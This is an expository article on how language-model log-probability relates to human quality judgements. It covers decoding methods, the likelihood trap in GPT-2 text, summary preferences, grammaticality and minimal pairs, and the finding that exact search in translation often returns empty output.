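# When a Language Model's Log-Probability Stops Tracking Human Judgements of Its Output

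## What log-probability measures and why it came to stand for quality

A language model takes an input, such as a question or a sentence to translate, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow. A program can use those probabilities to write. Researchers in translation, summarisation and dialogue have long also used a text's probability to measure how good it is. This measure works over a middle range of probabilities, but the outputs with the very highest probability are often empty, cut short or repetitive. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern the likelihood trap.

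### Tokens, the chain rule and log-probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. No table could hold a probability for every text. With 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A model therefore computes something much smaller, the probability of each possible next token given the input and the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability then yields the probability of a whole text. For an input x and an output y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

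p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is an exact identity. The last token is a special end marker, so stopping has a probability like any other step.

A product of many small probabilities is awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output whose log-probability is one nat higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

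Suppose a model has to translate the German sentence "Der Hund schläft." Here are invented but plausible probabilities for one English version, "The dog is sleeping."

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Log-probability (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| dog | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.62 |
| is | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.31 |
| sleeping | 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.53 |
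| . | 0.90 | −0.11 | −1.64 |
| end marker | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.69 |

The sentence has a log-probability of −1.69, or a probability of 0.185. If the model gives "sleeps" a probability of 0.45 after "The dog", with the full stop and the end marker as before, "The dog sleeps." has a log-probability of −1.57, or a probability of 0.208. Both translations are right, and the gap of 0.12 nats reflects only which wording is more usual under the model. Log-probability also depends on length, because each token with a probability below one adds a negative term to the total. A longer output therefore starts at a disadvantage against a shorter one.

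### Training by maximum likelihood

A language model learns its probabilities from a corpus, a large collection of text that people wrote. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average negative log-probability over the corpus. Minimizing this average is the same as maximizing the probability of the corpus, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood.

This procedure produces frequencies because the average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often writers chose each continuation. If writers continued a context with "sleeps" 45% of the time, a model that gives "sleeps" the probability a incurs an average loss of −0.45 log a − 0.55 log(1 − a), which is smallest when a = 0.45. A perfectly fitted model would therefore reproduce the rate at which each text occurs. In Aboulalaâ's words, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct".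 The loss does not measure truth, usefulness or style, and a clumsy sentence that a thousand people wrote counts a thousand times.

Maximum likelihood also penalises two kinds of error unequally. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model, the sum over texts of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the frequency in the corpus and Q the model's probability. Because P weights each term, giving a near-zero probability to a text that does occur incurs a large penalty. Giving probability to a text that never occurs is penalised only indirectly, because it leaves less probability for the texts that do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training pushes models to give good text a high probability but does little to ensure that all high-probability text is good.

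### Decoding

Decoding is any procedure that turns next-token probabilities into an output. Some procedures look for the mode, the output to which the model gives the highest probability. Searching for the mode is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, defines decoding in translation this way and explains why nobody can do it by listing every candidate. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the possible translations of up to 20 words outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

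Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the example, it writes "The dog", picks "is" (0.50) over "sleeps" (0.45), and ends up with the less probable of the two sentences because it cannot go back. Beam search makes this less likely by keeping the k best partial outputs, extending each by every token in the vocabulary, and again keeping the best k. With k = 2, it carries both "The dog is" and "The dog sleeps" forward and returns the second. Many versions also adjust the final score for length. Beam search can still fail to find the mode. This is called a search error, as opposed to a model error, where the model scores a worse output above a better one.

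Other procedures draw tokens at random. Plain sampling, or ancestral sampling, draws each token with the probability that the model gives it, so "The dog is sleeping." would come up in 18 or 19 runs out of 100. Its weakness is the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will generate the rest of the text from a context that includes the mistake.

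Three common adjustments reduce sampling from the tail. Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so if "naps" has the remaining 0.05 after "The dog", its probability drops to about 0.005. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few candidates after "The capital of France is" and many after "The story begins with". With p = 0.9, it would keep "is" and "sleeps" after "The dog" and drop "naps".

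Temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, which has a different effect from raising the probabilities of whole outputs to a power. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four possible outputs. Two begin with A and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 0.25 each. A and B are equally likely as first tokens, so no token-level temperature can make one more likely than the other. Squaring the probabilities of the whole outputs and rescaling them raises the total for outputs beginning with A from 0.5 to 0.58.

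Entropy helps explain why sampling rarely returns the mode, a model's most probable output. A model's entropy is the average negative log-probability of outputs sampled from it. It is low when a few outputs hold nearly all the probability and high when many share it. Aboulalaâ compares this to tossing a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a log-probability of −10.5 nats, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence, with ten tails, has a log-probability of −32.5 nats, which is minus the entropy. Each such sequence is far less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that sampling is much more likely to return one.

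According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and sampling with temperature and top-p is now the norm. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, for example, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Several of the newest models no longer let users change these settings.

### How people judge the output

One of the two main ways researchers collect readers' judgements is with a rating scale. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate short continuations of news text on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, had five annotators score each output on an eight-point scale for qualities such as fluency and adequacy. The most careful schemes come from translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), professional translators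 first mark minor and major errors and then give a score from 0 to 100%, guided by written descriptions of what scores mean. A score of 85% or above means that the translation conveys the complete meaning in perfectly natural language, and 20% or below means that the text needs retranslating from scratch.

The other way is pairwise preference, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, uses this method. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and also rated some on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Pairwise choices tend to be more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about the right label for a text but agreed more on which of two texts was better, so they converted the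 labels into pairwise preferences.

Even the steadier judgements vary. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. In the translation study, two professionals scoring the same output differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 when they saw translations one at a time, and by 17 when they saw three side by side. In what follows, "human judgement" therefore means an average over several people or many outputs. A modest correlation between the score and that average may be partly due to noise in the ratings, as well as to faults in the score.

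Human evaluation is also slow and expensive, so much of the evidence from translation relies on an automatic score. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best known one, BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with one or more professional reference translations. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the fraction of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often, so "the the the the" scores low. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four fractions by a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of output shorter than the references. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but papers usually report it multiplied by 100.

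A companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), reported correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between BLEU and human ratings for Chinese–English translation. Those figures compare five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. They support using BLEU to rank whole systems but give little support for using it to judge single sentences. For example, if the reference is "The dog is sleeping.", the good translation "The dog sleeps." shares no three-word sequence with it and would get a BLEU score of zero if it were the entire test. Newer automatic scores can also mislead. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but professional annotators placed it considerably lower, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*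 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

### Two substitutions

Developers want text that people judge to be good. They use log-probability as a proxy for that judgement at two separate points, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the two.

Likelihood first replaces quality in training, where the model learns to maximise the likelihood of a corpus. People can't rate every step of a training run, but human-written text is plentiful. Stiennon and colleagues list several ways in which maximising likelihood differs from maximising quality. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish grave errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It rewards the model for assigning probability to the bad texts in the corpus as well as the good. The model also trains on text by people but generates by continuing its own text, so its errors lead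 it into contexts that it never met in training.

The second substitution comes in decoding, where the log-probability of a single output stands in for its quality. This is a much stronger step, because training uses likelihood only as an average over texts that people wrote, while decoding uses it to rank individual candidates, including strings that no person would write. It can fail even if the first substitution works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", which is a common and usually reasonable reply in conversation. A model with perfectly accurate frequencies might well rank it first in response to many remarks, but a chatbot that always gave it would be a poor conversation partner.

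The classic reason to expect the second substitution to work comes from Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM. Their 1990 paper, *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated a French sentence as a translation of some particular English sentence, and the task was to recover that English sentence. If the probabilities are accurate, a candidate with probability p is correct with probability p, so choosing the most probable candidate gives the smallest chance of error. The same group repeated the argument in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*.

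The argument is sound if the probabilities are accurate and there is a single right answer, with every other answer equally wrong. The IBM group granted in the same paper that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations and that the choice among them is largely a matter of taste. In the running example, if the translator had "The dog is sleeping." in mind and the decoder returns "The dog sleeps.", the output is by this standard an error, exactly as bad as returning nothing.

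Brown and colleagues split 38 English sentences of at most ten words into individual words and had a simple language model, which looked only at the two preceding words, find the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another eight with their meaning intact; the other six made no sense. This was a good result for 1990, and it showed that probability can distinguish sensible sentences from nonsense. But all the candidates for a given sentence had the same words and the same length, so the test could not have revealed a bias towards short or repetitive output. The group also expected worse results on longer sentences.

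Log-probability was also convenient. A model already computes it, so ranking outputs by it requires no raters or reference translations. It serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing wanted, and a decoder can search for outputs that score higher on it, limited only by computing power. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people select for or optimise the measure.

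## How well log-probability agrees with human ratings

Much of the early evidence on how log-probability relates to quality came from beam search. Researchers in translation and image captioning had long known that a wider beam, which tends to find more probable outputs, eventually lowers BLEU scores. That finding concerns only outputs with high log-probability, but Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate text from across the full range of log-probabilities.

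### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the first 20 words of a news article and had it generate continuations of exactly 30 tokens. They fixed the length because people find very short texts hard to judge. This also means that the tendency of shorter texts to have higher log-probabilities can't explain the result.

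The researchers picked 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities, and crowdworkers rated them on the five-point scale. The paper gives the number of workers as 146, but its appendix gives 136. Each worker had first passed a test with five sample continuations. The resulting curve has 20 points, each the average rating of five continuations with similar log-probabilities.

Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, −58 is about −1.9 nats per token, or a geometric mean probability of roughly one in seven. The paper illustrates the curve with continuations of two openings, one about the start of the Atlanta Falcons' football season and the other a complaint about a company's phone menu.

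| Opening | Log-probability | Average probability per token | Start of the continuation | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons | −177 | 0.3% | "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology assessment" | Nonsense |
| Falcons | −74 | 8% | "team afloat and looks closer to the 2010 Atlanta Falcons" | Reasonable |
| Falcons | −14 | 63% | "team in the thick of the NFC South race", then the opening again | Repetition |
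| Phone menu | −229 | 0.05% | "answer from a female administratoria", then strings of letters | Nonsense |
| Phone menu | −86 | 6% | "message or call on line, so I suppose" | Reasonable |
| Phone menu | −23 | 46% | "link to a phone number here", then the opening again | Repetition |

The descriptions in the last column come from Zhang and colleagues. The crowdworkers gave only a rating for overall quality.

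Both of the most probable continuations finish the sentence sensibly and then copy the opening word for word. Copying lowers the log-probability very little, because once a model has reproduced the first few words of an earlier passage, it gives the next word of that passage a probability close to one. Twenty such tokens together may lower the total by only a few nats. An original sentence of the same length lowers it more, because each choice of subject, verb and detail is less predictable.

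The curve rests on 100 short texts from a single model, and the raters were noisy. In a separate check with five raters per task, their agreement had a kappa of 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues also sent the same tasks to workers at midnight and at noon, and the two groups ranked the decoding methods in the same way, so averages over many ratings were stable. However, that check comes from a much larger part of the study, which compared decoding methods using more than 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 samples, and the curve is based on far less data. The fall at the top is large enough to see in the examples, but the figure of −58 is only a rough location.

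The point where log-probability stops tracking human ratings also depends on the opening. For one opening, 99.5% of the samples drawn from GPT-2 fell below −58, so plain sampling would almost never have reached the bad region above it. For others, nearly half of the samples lay above −58. Some openings leave less doubt about what comes next, and a log-probability of −50 is ordinary after them. This variation was one of the difficulties for selective sampling, a decoding method the same researchers built around a fixed cutoff.

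The larger comparison supports the rising part of the curve. Plain sampling, which produced the least probable text of the methods tested, received the lowest ratings by a wide margin, and ratings tended to go up as the method became less random. But log-probability doesn't fully explain the ratings even in this region. In another experiment, raters compared pairs of continuations with the same total log-probability, one drawn by plain sampling and one at temperature 0.7, and clearly preferred those drawn at 0.7. The difference was less clear for two other decoding settings. A likely reason for the preference is that very different sets of tokens can have the same total. The log-probabilities of 30 moderately likely tokens can add up to −74, and so can those of 27 very likely tokens and three absurd ones that a reader will notice.

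### Beam search and repetition

The continuations in that study stopped after 30 tokens, which leaves room for little more than one copy of the opening. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) used the same size of GPT-2 to generate passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods and compared them with human-written text.

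The study measured probability as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A passage counted as stuck in repetition if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Log-probability per token (nats) | Passages stuck in repetition |
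|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 partial outputs | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | −1.25 | 8.86% |
| People | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |

At the rates in the first row and the human row, 200 tokens of beam search text have a log-probability of about −78 and 200 tokens of human text about −503, so GPT-2 assigns the beam search text more than 10^180 times the probability. Holtzman and colleagues point out that this rules out search error as the main explanation. If beam search had merely missed better text with a higher score, natural text should score above beam search's output, but it scores far below.

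One example from Holtzman and colleagues starts from a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search begins a plausible sentence about the researchers behind the discovery, names the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, and then repeats that name until the passage ends. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so a decoder that always looks for probable text stays in the loop. When Holtzman and colleagues fed GPT-2 the sentence "I don't know." over and over, the sentence's probability rose with each repetition. The same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, including phrases made of random words.

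Beam search got stuck in loops less often than greedy decoding, but this is weak evidence that better search helps. Wider beams produced shorter texts, which have less room to loop. When beam search kept 64 or more partial outputs, GPT-2 wrote nothing after the unicorn story's opening.

The two studies agree quite well when log-probability is measured per token. The turning point at −58 is −1.94 per token, a little above the human average of −2.52. The "reasonable" Falcons continuation is at −2.47, almost equal to that average. The comparison is rough because the openings and lengths differed, but it suggests that readers like GPT-2's text best when it is about as predictable as human writing, or slightly more so.

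Holtzman and colleagues collected human judgements only for text from the sampling methods. They argue against beam search using printed examples and a program that counts repetition loops.

### Ratings of beam search in 2026

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings from a public dataset, on a scale from 1 to 5. Beam search scored lowest, with a mean of 2.00. Contrastive search, which picks among the most likely tokens but penalises text that resembles what came before, averaged 2.30. Human-written text averaged only 3.26, so these raters were strict, and the 1.26-point gap between human text and beam search is large for the part of the scale they used.

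In the same study, Garcés Arias and colleagues trained a detector, a classifier that estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text. Across 300 data points, the rank correlation between this estimate and the quality rating was 0.097, too small to distinguish reliably from zero (p = 0.092). This correlation is easy to misread because the detector's estimate is different from the probability that a language model gives to the text. The two are related, though, because the detector's only inputs are the average log-probability per token under a reference model and a measure of how varied the wording is.

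Two of the paper's examples help explain why the correlation is so weak. In a beam search passage, an army officer commands the 1st Battalion of a regiment, then the 2nd, then the 3rd, and the detector gives the passage a probability of 1.00 of being machine-written. A contrastive search passage turns into broken words and stray digits, and the detector gives it 0.88. Repetitive text and gibberish both look unlike human writing, and readers dislike both. But some text that passes for human is also incoherent, since varied wording and ordinary predictability don't guarantee that a passage makes sense. The result is indirect evidence about log-probability, but it shows that a text can have the same simple statistics as human writing and still be poor.

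Garcés Arias and colleagues also measured how highly language models rank the words that people write. They used five open models, from GPT-2 to 2024 models such as Llama 3, and human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. The writer's token was the model's most probable token only about half the time. About 18% of the tokens fell outside the top ten, and 8% outside the top fifty. In a separate analysis of three sizes of GPT-2, 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, fell outside the top ten, compared with 12% for function words such as "the" and "of". The improbable tokens are therefore mostly the ones that carry the information. A decoder that picks only the most probable tokens loses many of the words that make a text specific, and human text, which contains these words, got the highest ratings.

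### Choosing between two summaries

Summarisation gives a model less freedom than continuing a story or news article, because the source text determines most of what a good summary should contain. In the Reddit summarisation project described above, the researchers took two summaries of the same post from the same model and checked how often labelers preferred the one with the higher log-probability. Random guessing would match the labelers' choice 50% of the time.

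The researchers scored the summaries with two supervised models, of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, trained by maximum likelihood to imitate human-written summaries. The summaries came from several models, including one that the researchers had trained further to produce what labelers prefer. The last column of the table shows how well a much simpler rule, always picking the longer summary, would have done.

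| Origin of the two summaries | Agreement between two labelers | Log-probability, 1.3B scorer | Log-probability, 6.7B scorer | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B preference-trained model | 60.4% | 48.0% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| News articles, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% | 45.7% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

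For the weakest model, log-probability was a useful guide to human judgements. The larger scorer agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs, while labelers agreed with one another on only 69%. For the better supervised model, log-probability agreed with labelers slightly less often than picking the longer summary did. For the preference-trained model, its agreement was no better than chance (the standard errors are about two points), and for news articles it was somewhat below chance. A larger scorer did not reliably improve agreement.

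Length explains part of this. The more probable summary was the shorter one in roughly 65 to 75% of pairs, while labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, which cover more of the source. This preference was strongest on news articles, where log-probability did worst. But length can't explain the drop from 54% to 48% between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models, because labelers' preference for longer summaries was almost the same in both cases, and the second model's bias towards short ones was, if anything, slightly weaker.

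There are two other possible explanations. The preference-trained model's summaries were harder to tell apart, since labelers agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs. The scorers were also supervised models, so they scored text from a model that had since learned to write differently. Some differences were still detectable, because a reward model, which learns to score outputs from people's choices, agreed with labelers on 62% of the same pairs.

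Log-probability also favoured copying. The more probable summary shared more of its word pairs with the source in 59 to 66% of cases, depending on the models. The repeated openings in the GPT-2 examples are an extreme form of the same tendency.

These pairs were ordinary samples at moderate temperatures, with no search for the most probable summary, so the likelihood trap in its strict sense doesn't apply. The results therefore qualify the idea that log-probability works well in the middle of its range. The curve for GPT-2 runs from about −229 to −14, and much of its rise reflects the difference between gibberish and sensible text. Among outputs that were all sensible, log-probability was much less informative about human judgements, and it became less informative as the models that wrote them improved.

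### Why probability and grammaticality differ

A grammatical sentence can still be bad because it is dull, false or absurd. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957. English speakers accept this as a sentence even though it is meaningless, but they reject the same words in reverse order. Chomsky predicted that ranking word sequences by probability would leave the grammatical and ungrammatical ones "scattered throughout the list".

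Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive that prediction from a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has a message m in mind, and some messages are much more common than others. The writer then puts the message into words, usually following the grammar but with a small probability ε of making a slip. If K different slips are possible at each step, any particular one has a probability of about ε/K. The log-probability of a string with d errors is then roughly

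log P(string) ≈ log P(m) + d × log(ε/K)

A language model that has learned the frequencies of its corpus returns a single log-probability, which is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how common the content is. The second is zero for a grammatical string and becomes more negative with each error.

Hu and colleagues discuss the sentence "Cordelia went to the store herself" and the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the message about an unnamed man has a probability of one in ten million, the message about Cordelia is 100,000 times less likely, and writers pick the wrong pronoun once in a thousand times. Ignoring other slips that could produce the same strings, the four possible sentences have the following probabilities.

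| Sentence | Grammatical? | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the store himself | Yes | 10⁻⁷ | −16.1 |
| He went to the store herself | No | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | Yes | 10⁻¹² | −27.6 |
| Cordelia went to the store himself | No | 10⁻¹⁵ | −34.5 |

The error lowers the log-probability by 6.9 nats in both cases, but the rare name lowers it by 11.5. The ungrammatical sentence about "he" therefore scores 4.6 nats higher than the grammatical one about Cordelia. A model that produced these numbers would have learned both the pronoun rule, since the error lowers the score by the same amount each time, and the fact that people seldom write about Cordelia.

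Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

### Comparing matched pairs

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to compare two strings that express the same message when only one contains an error. Because log P(m) appears in both log-probabilities, subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves only the effect of the error. Linguists call two such strings a minimal pair. "He went to the store himself" and "He went to the store herself" come close to one. The strings must match in meaning, and similar spelling isn't enough. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by a single letter, but a reader will take the second as a botched version of "The moon emerges", which is a far more common message.

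Researchers have built large collections of minimal pairs to test what language models know about grammar. The best known is BLiMP, released in 2020, which contains about 67,000 English pairs generated from templates. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Hu and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion) on BLiMP and several similar collections. The models passed about 80% of the English pairs.

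They also tested the explanation behind the method on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. If log-probability depends mainly on content, the scores of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, so a common message should score high in both its correct and its faulty version. They found this correlation in both languages and for every model, and it was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning.

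A further test used sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax, which native speakers had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale. The gap in ratings between the two sentences in a pair tended to be bigger when the gap in log-probability was bigger. In English this correlation was weaker for loosely matched pairs, as the account predicts. The Chinese data did not clearly show this pattern, perhaps because there were only 213 pairs or because the measure of similarity was less accurate.

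Raw scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences less well than comparisons within matched pairs do. When Hu and colleagues ranked all the English sentences together, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections. Matched pairs did only slightly better, at 80%, but the pooled test was fairly easy. Most of its sentences came from minimal pairs, so the two groups had similar content on average. The overlap would be greater for texts that differ freely in content.

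The most successful corrections divide by length. One takes the average log-probability per token. The other, which Lau, Clark and Lappin studied in their 2017 paper *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, first subtracts from each token's log-probability the logarithm of its overall frequency in text. This offsets the penalty for a rare word such as "Cordelia" but not for an unusual combination of ordinary words, which may be why it helps only somewhat.

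Some critics see the need for pairs as a failing of the models. Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with, and that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that no threshold on raw probability could do this. Probabilities sum to one, so only a finite number of strings can lie above any given positive value. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, because sentences have no maximum length. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero must therefore outrank infinitely many grammatical ones. This rules out such a threshold, but a model may still have some other way of judging a sentence in isolation, as people evidently do.

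Hu and colleagues ask why models nearly always write grammatical text if the scores overlap so much. Their formula suggests an answer. A faulty version of a common message can score higher than many rare but correct sentences, yet all the faulty strings together hold only about ε of the total probability. When ε is tiny, a model rarely samples a faulty string, but ranking strings by their individual scores can still put faulty ones above correct ones.

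The same distinction matters for judging quality. Continuations of a story carry different messages, so ranking them by log-probability largely ranks them by how common their content is. The Falcons continuation at −14 is flawless English, and its fault is that it contains nothing new for the reader. Log-probability should be a better guide to quality in translation, because every candidate is supposed to express the same message, as in a minimal pair. But the search can include candidates that don't express it, and the output a translation model scores highest is often empty.

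## The view that the trained model is at fault

One explanation of the likelihood trap is faulty training. People almost never leave a translation blank or end a news article by repeating one phrase forty times, so a model with accurate probabilities would give such texts very low probability. On this view, a trained model that gives one of them the highest probability has learned the wrong probabilities and needs better training.

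Leo Gao argues for this view in *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an essay about GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues had taken GPT-2's loops as a sign that decoders should not aim for the most probable text. Gao replies that the most probable text under an ideal model of English would by definition be the most likely English text, and that the model's probabilities would already reflect how rarely people write in loops. He concludes that "the fault lies with the training objective, not the sampling objective". The step from the rarity of loops to their low ranking is open to dispute, since a kind of text can be rare as a whole and still include the most probable single string. If Gao is right, though, better training should push bad outputs down the ranking, which researchers can check. Most of the evidence comes from neural machine translation, where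 an empty output is always wrong.

### Wider beams and shorter translations

Developers of older, statistical translation systems commonly kept 100 to 500 partial translations during search, and a wider beam usually gave better output. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested the University of Edinburgh's neural systems for eight language pairs and found that widening the beam helped only up to a point. BLEU peaked at a beam size between 4, for Czech–English, and about 30, for English–Romanian, and in almost every case it fell at larger sizes. The wider beams found outputs with higher log-probability, but those outputs were worse, mainly because they were shorter.

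*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) uses a Chinese–English translation system to explain why wider beams shorten the output. A wider beam keeps less likely continuations, including early end markers, so it collects more short candidates. Shorter candidates also tend to have higher log-probabilities, so the decoder chooses a short one from candidates that are already too short. Statistical systems had some protection against this because they stopped only after covering the whole source sentence, whereas a neural system stops whenever it produces the end marker.

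Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam much further in a Russian–English system.

| Beam size | BLEU | Length relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 |

At a beam size of 1,000, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The drop in length accounts for nearly all of the fall in BLEU. For a length ratio r below 1, BLEU's brevity penalty is exp(1 − 1/r), which is 0.89 at r = 0.90 and 0.11 at r = 0.31. That change alone would lower a score of 24.9 to about 3. METEOR, another automatic score, also fell, from 30.9 to 12.8, so the collapse is not just an artifact of BLEU.

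Wide beams also produce more copies of the untranslated source sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that copies made up 2.6% of an English–French system's outputs with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The first word of a copy has a low probability, so a narrow beam usually drops the copy. The model had learned from faulty data, in which some source sentences were paired with copies of themselves.

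### Exact search

Beam search can't show what lies beyond the widest beam. Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, tried to get around this by pooling lists of 50 candidates from different German–English systems. In a test on telephone conversations, the weaker system scored a candidate from a stronger system's list above its own choice in only 2.5% of cases. They concluded that search errors were rare and that the models, not the search, needed improving. But all the lists came from beam search, so they could not include an output that beam search always discards.

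Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the true mode, the translation with the highest probability under the model. Their method works because this kind of neural network never assigns a token a probability of exactly 1, so the total log-probability always falls as a translation gets longer. Once a partial translation scores below some finished translation, none of its continuations can score higher than the finished one, and the search can discard them all without examining them.

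The search starts with the log-probability of ordinary beam search's output as a bound. It then extends one partial translation at a time, token by token, and backtracks as soon as the partial translation's log-probability drops below the bound. If it reaches a finished translation with a higher score, that score becomes the new bound. When nothing remains to explore, the best finished translation is the mode.

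In the earlier example, beam search returns "The dog sleeps." with a log-probability of −1.57. A first token with a probability of 0.05 has a log-probability of −3.00, so the search can reject every translation that begins with it. "The" has a probability of 0.60, so at most one other first token can have the 0.21 needed to avoid rejection. At each step the search tries the end marker before any other token, because completing a high-scoring translation early raises the bound and reduces the remaining work.

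Stahlberg and Byrne ran the method on 2,169 sentences of English news, using a model trained to translate English into German. The model used the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
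| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search produced good translations only because it so often failed to find the most probable output. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still failed to find it for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg likens relying on narrow beams to "fighting fire with fire", since it uses search errors to hide a model error.

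The result held across several networks. An older recurrent model ranked the empty output first for 47.7% of sentences, a convolutional model for 41.2% and a larger Transformer for 25.8%. Banning the empty output did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the top-ranked outputs were still less than half its length.

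### How length decides the winner

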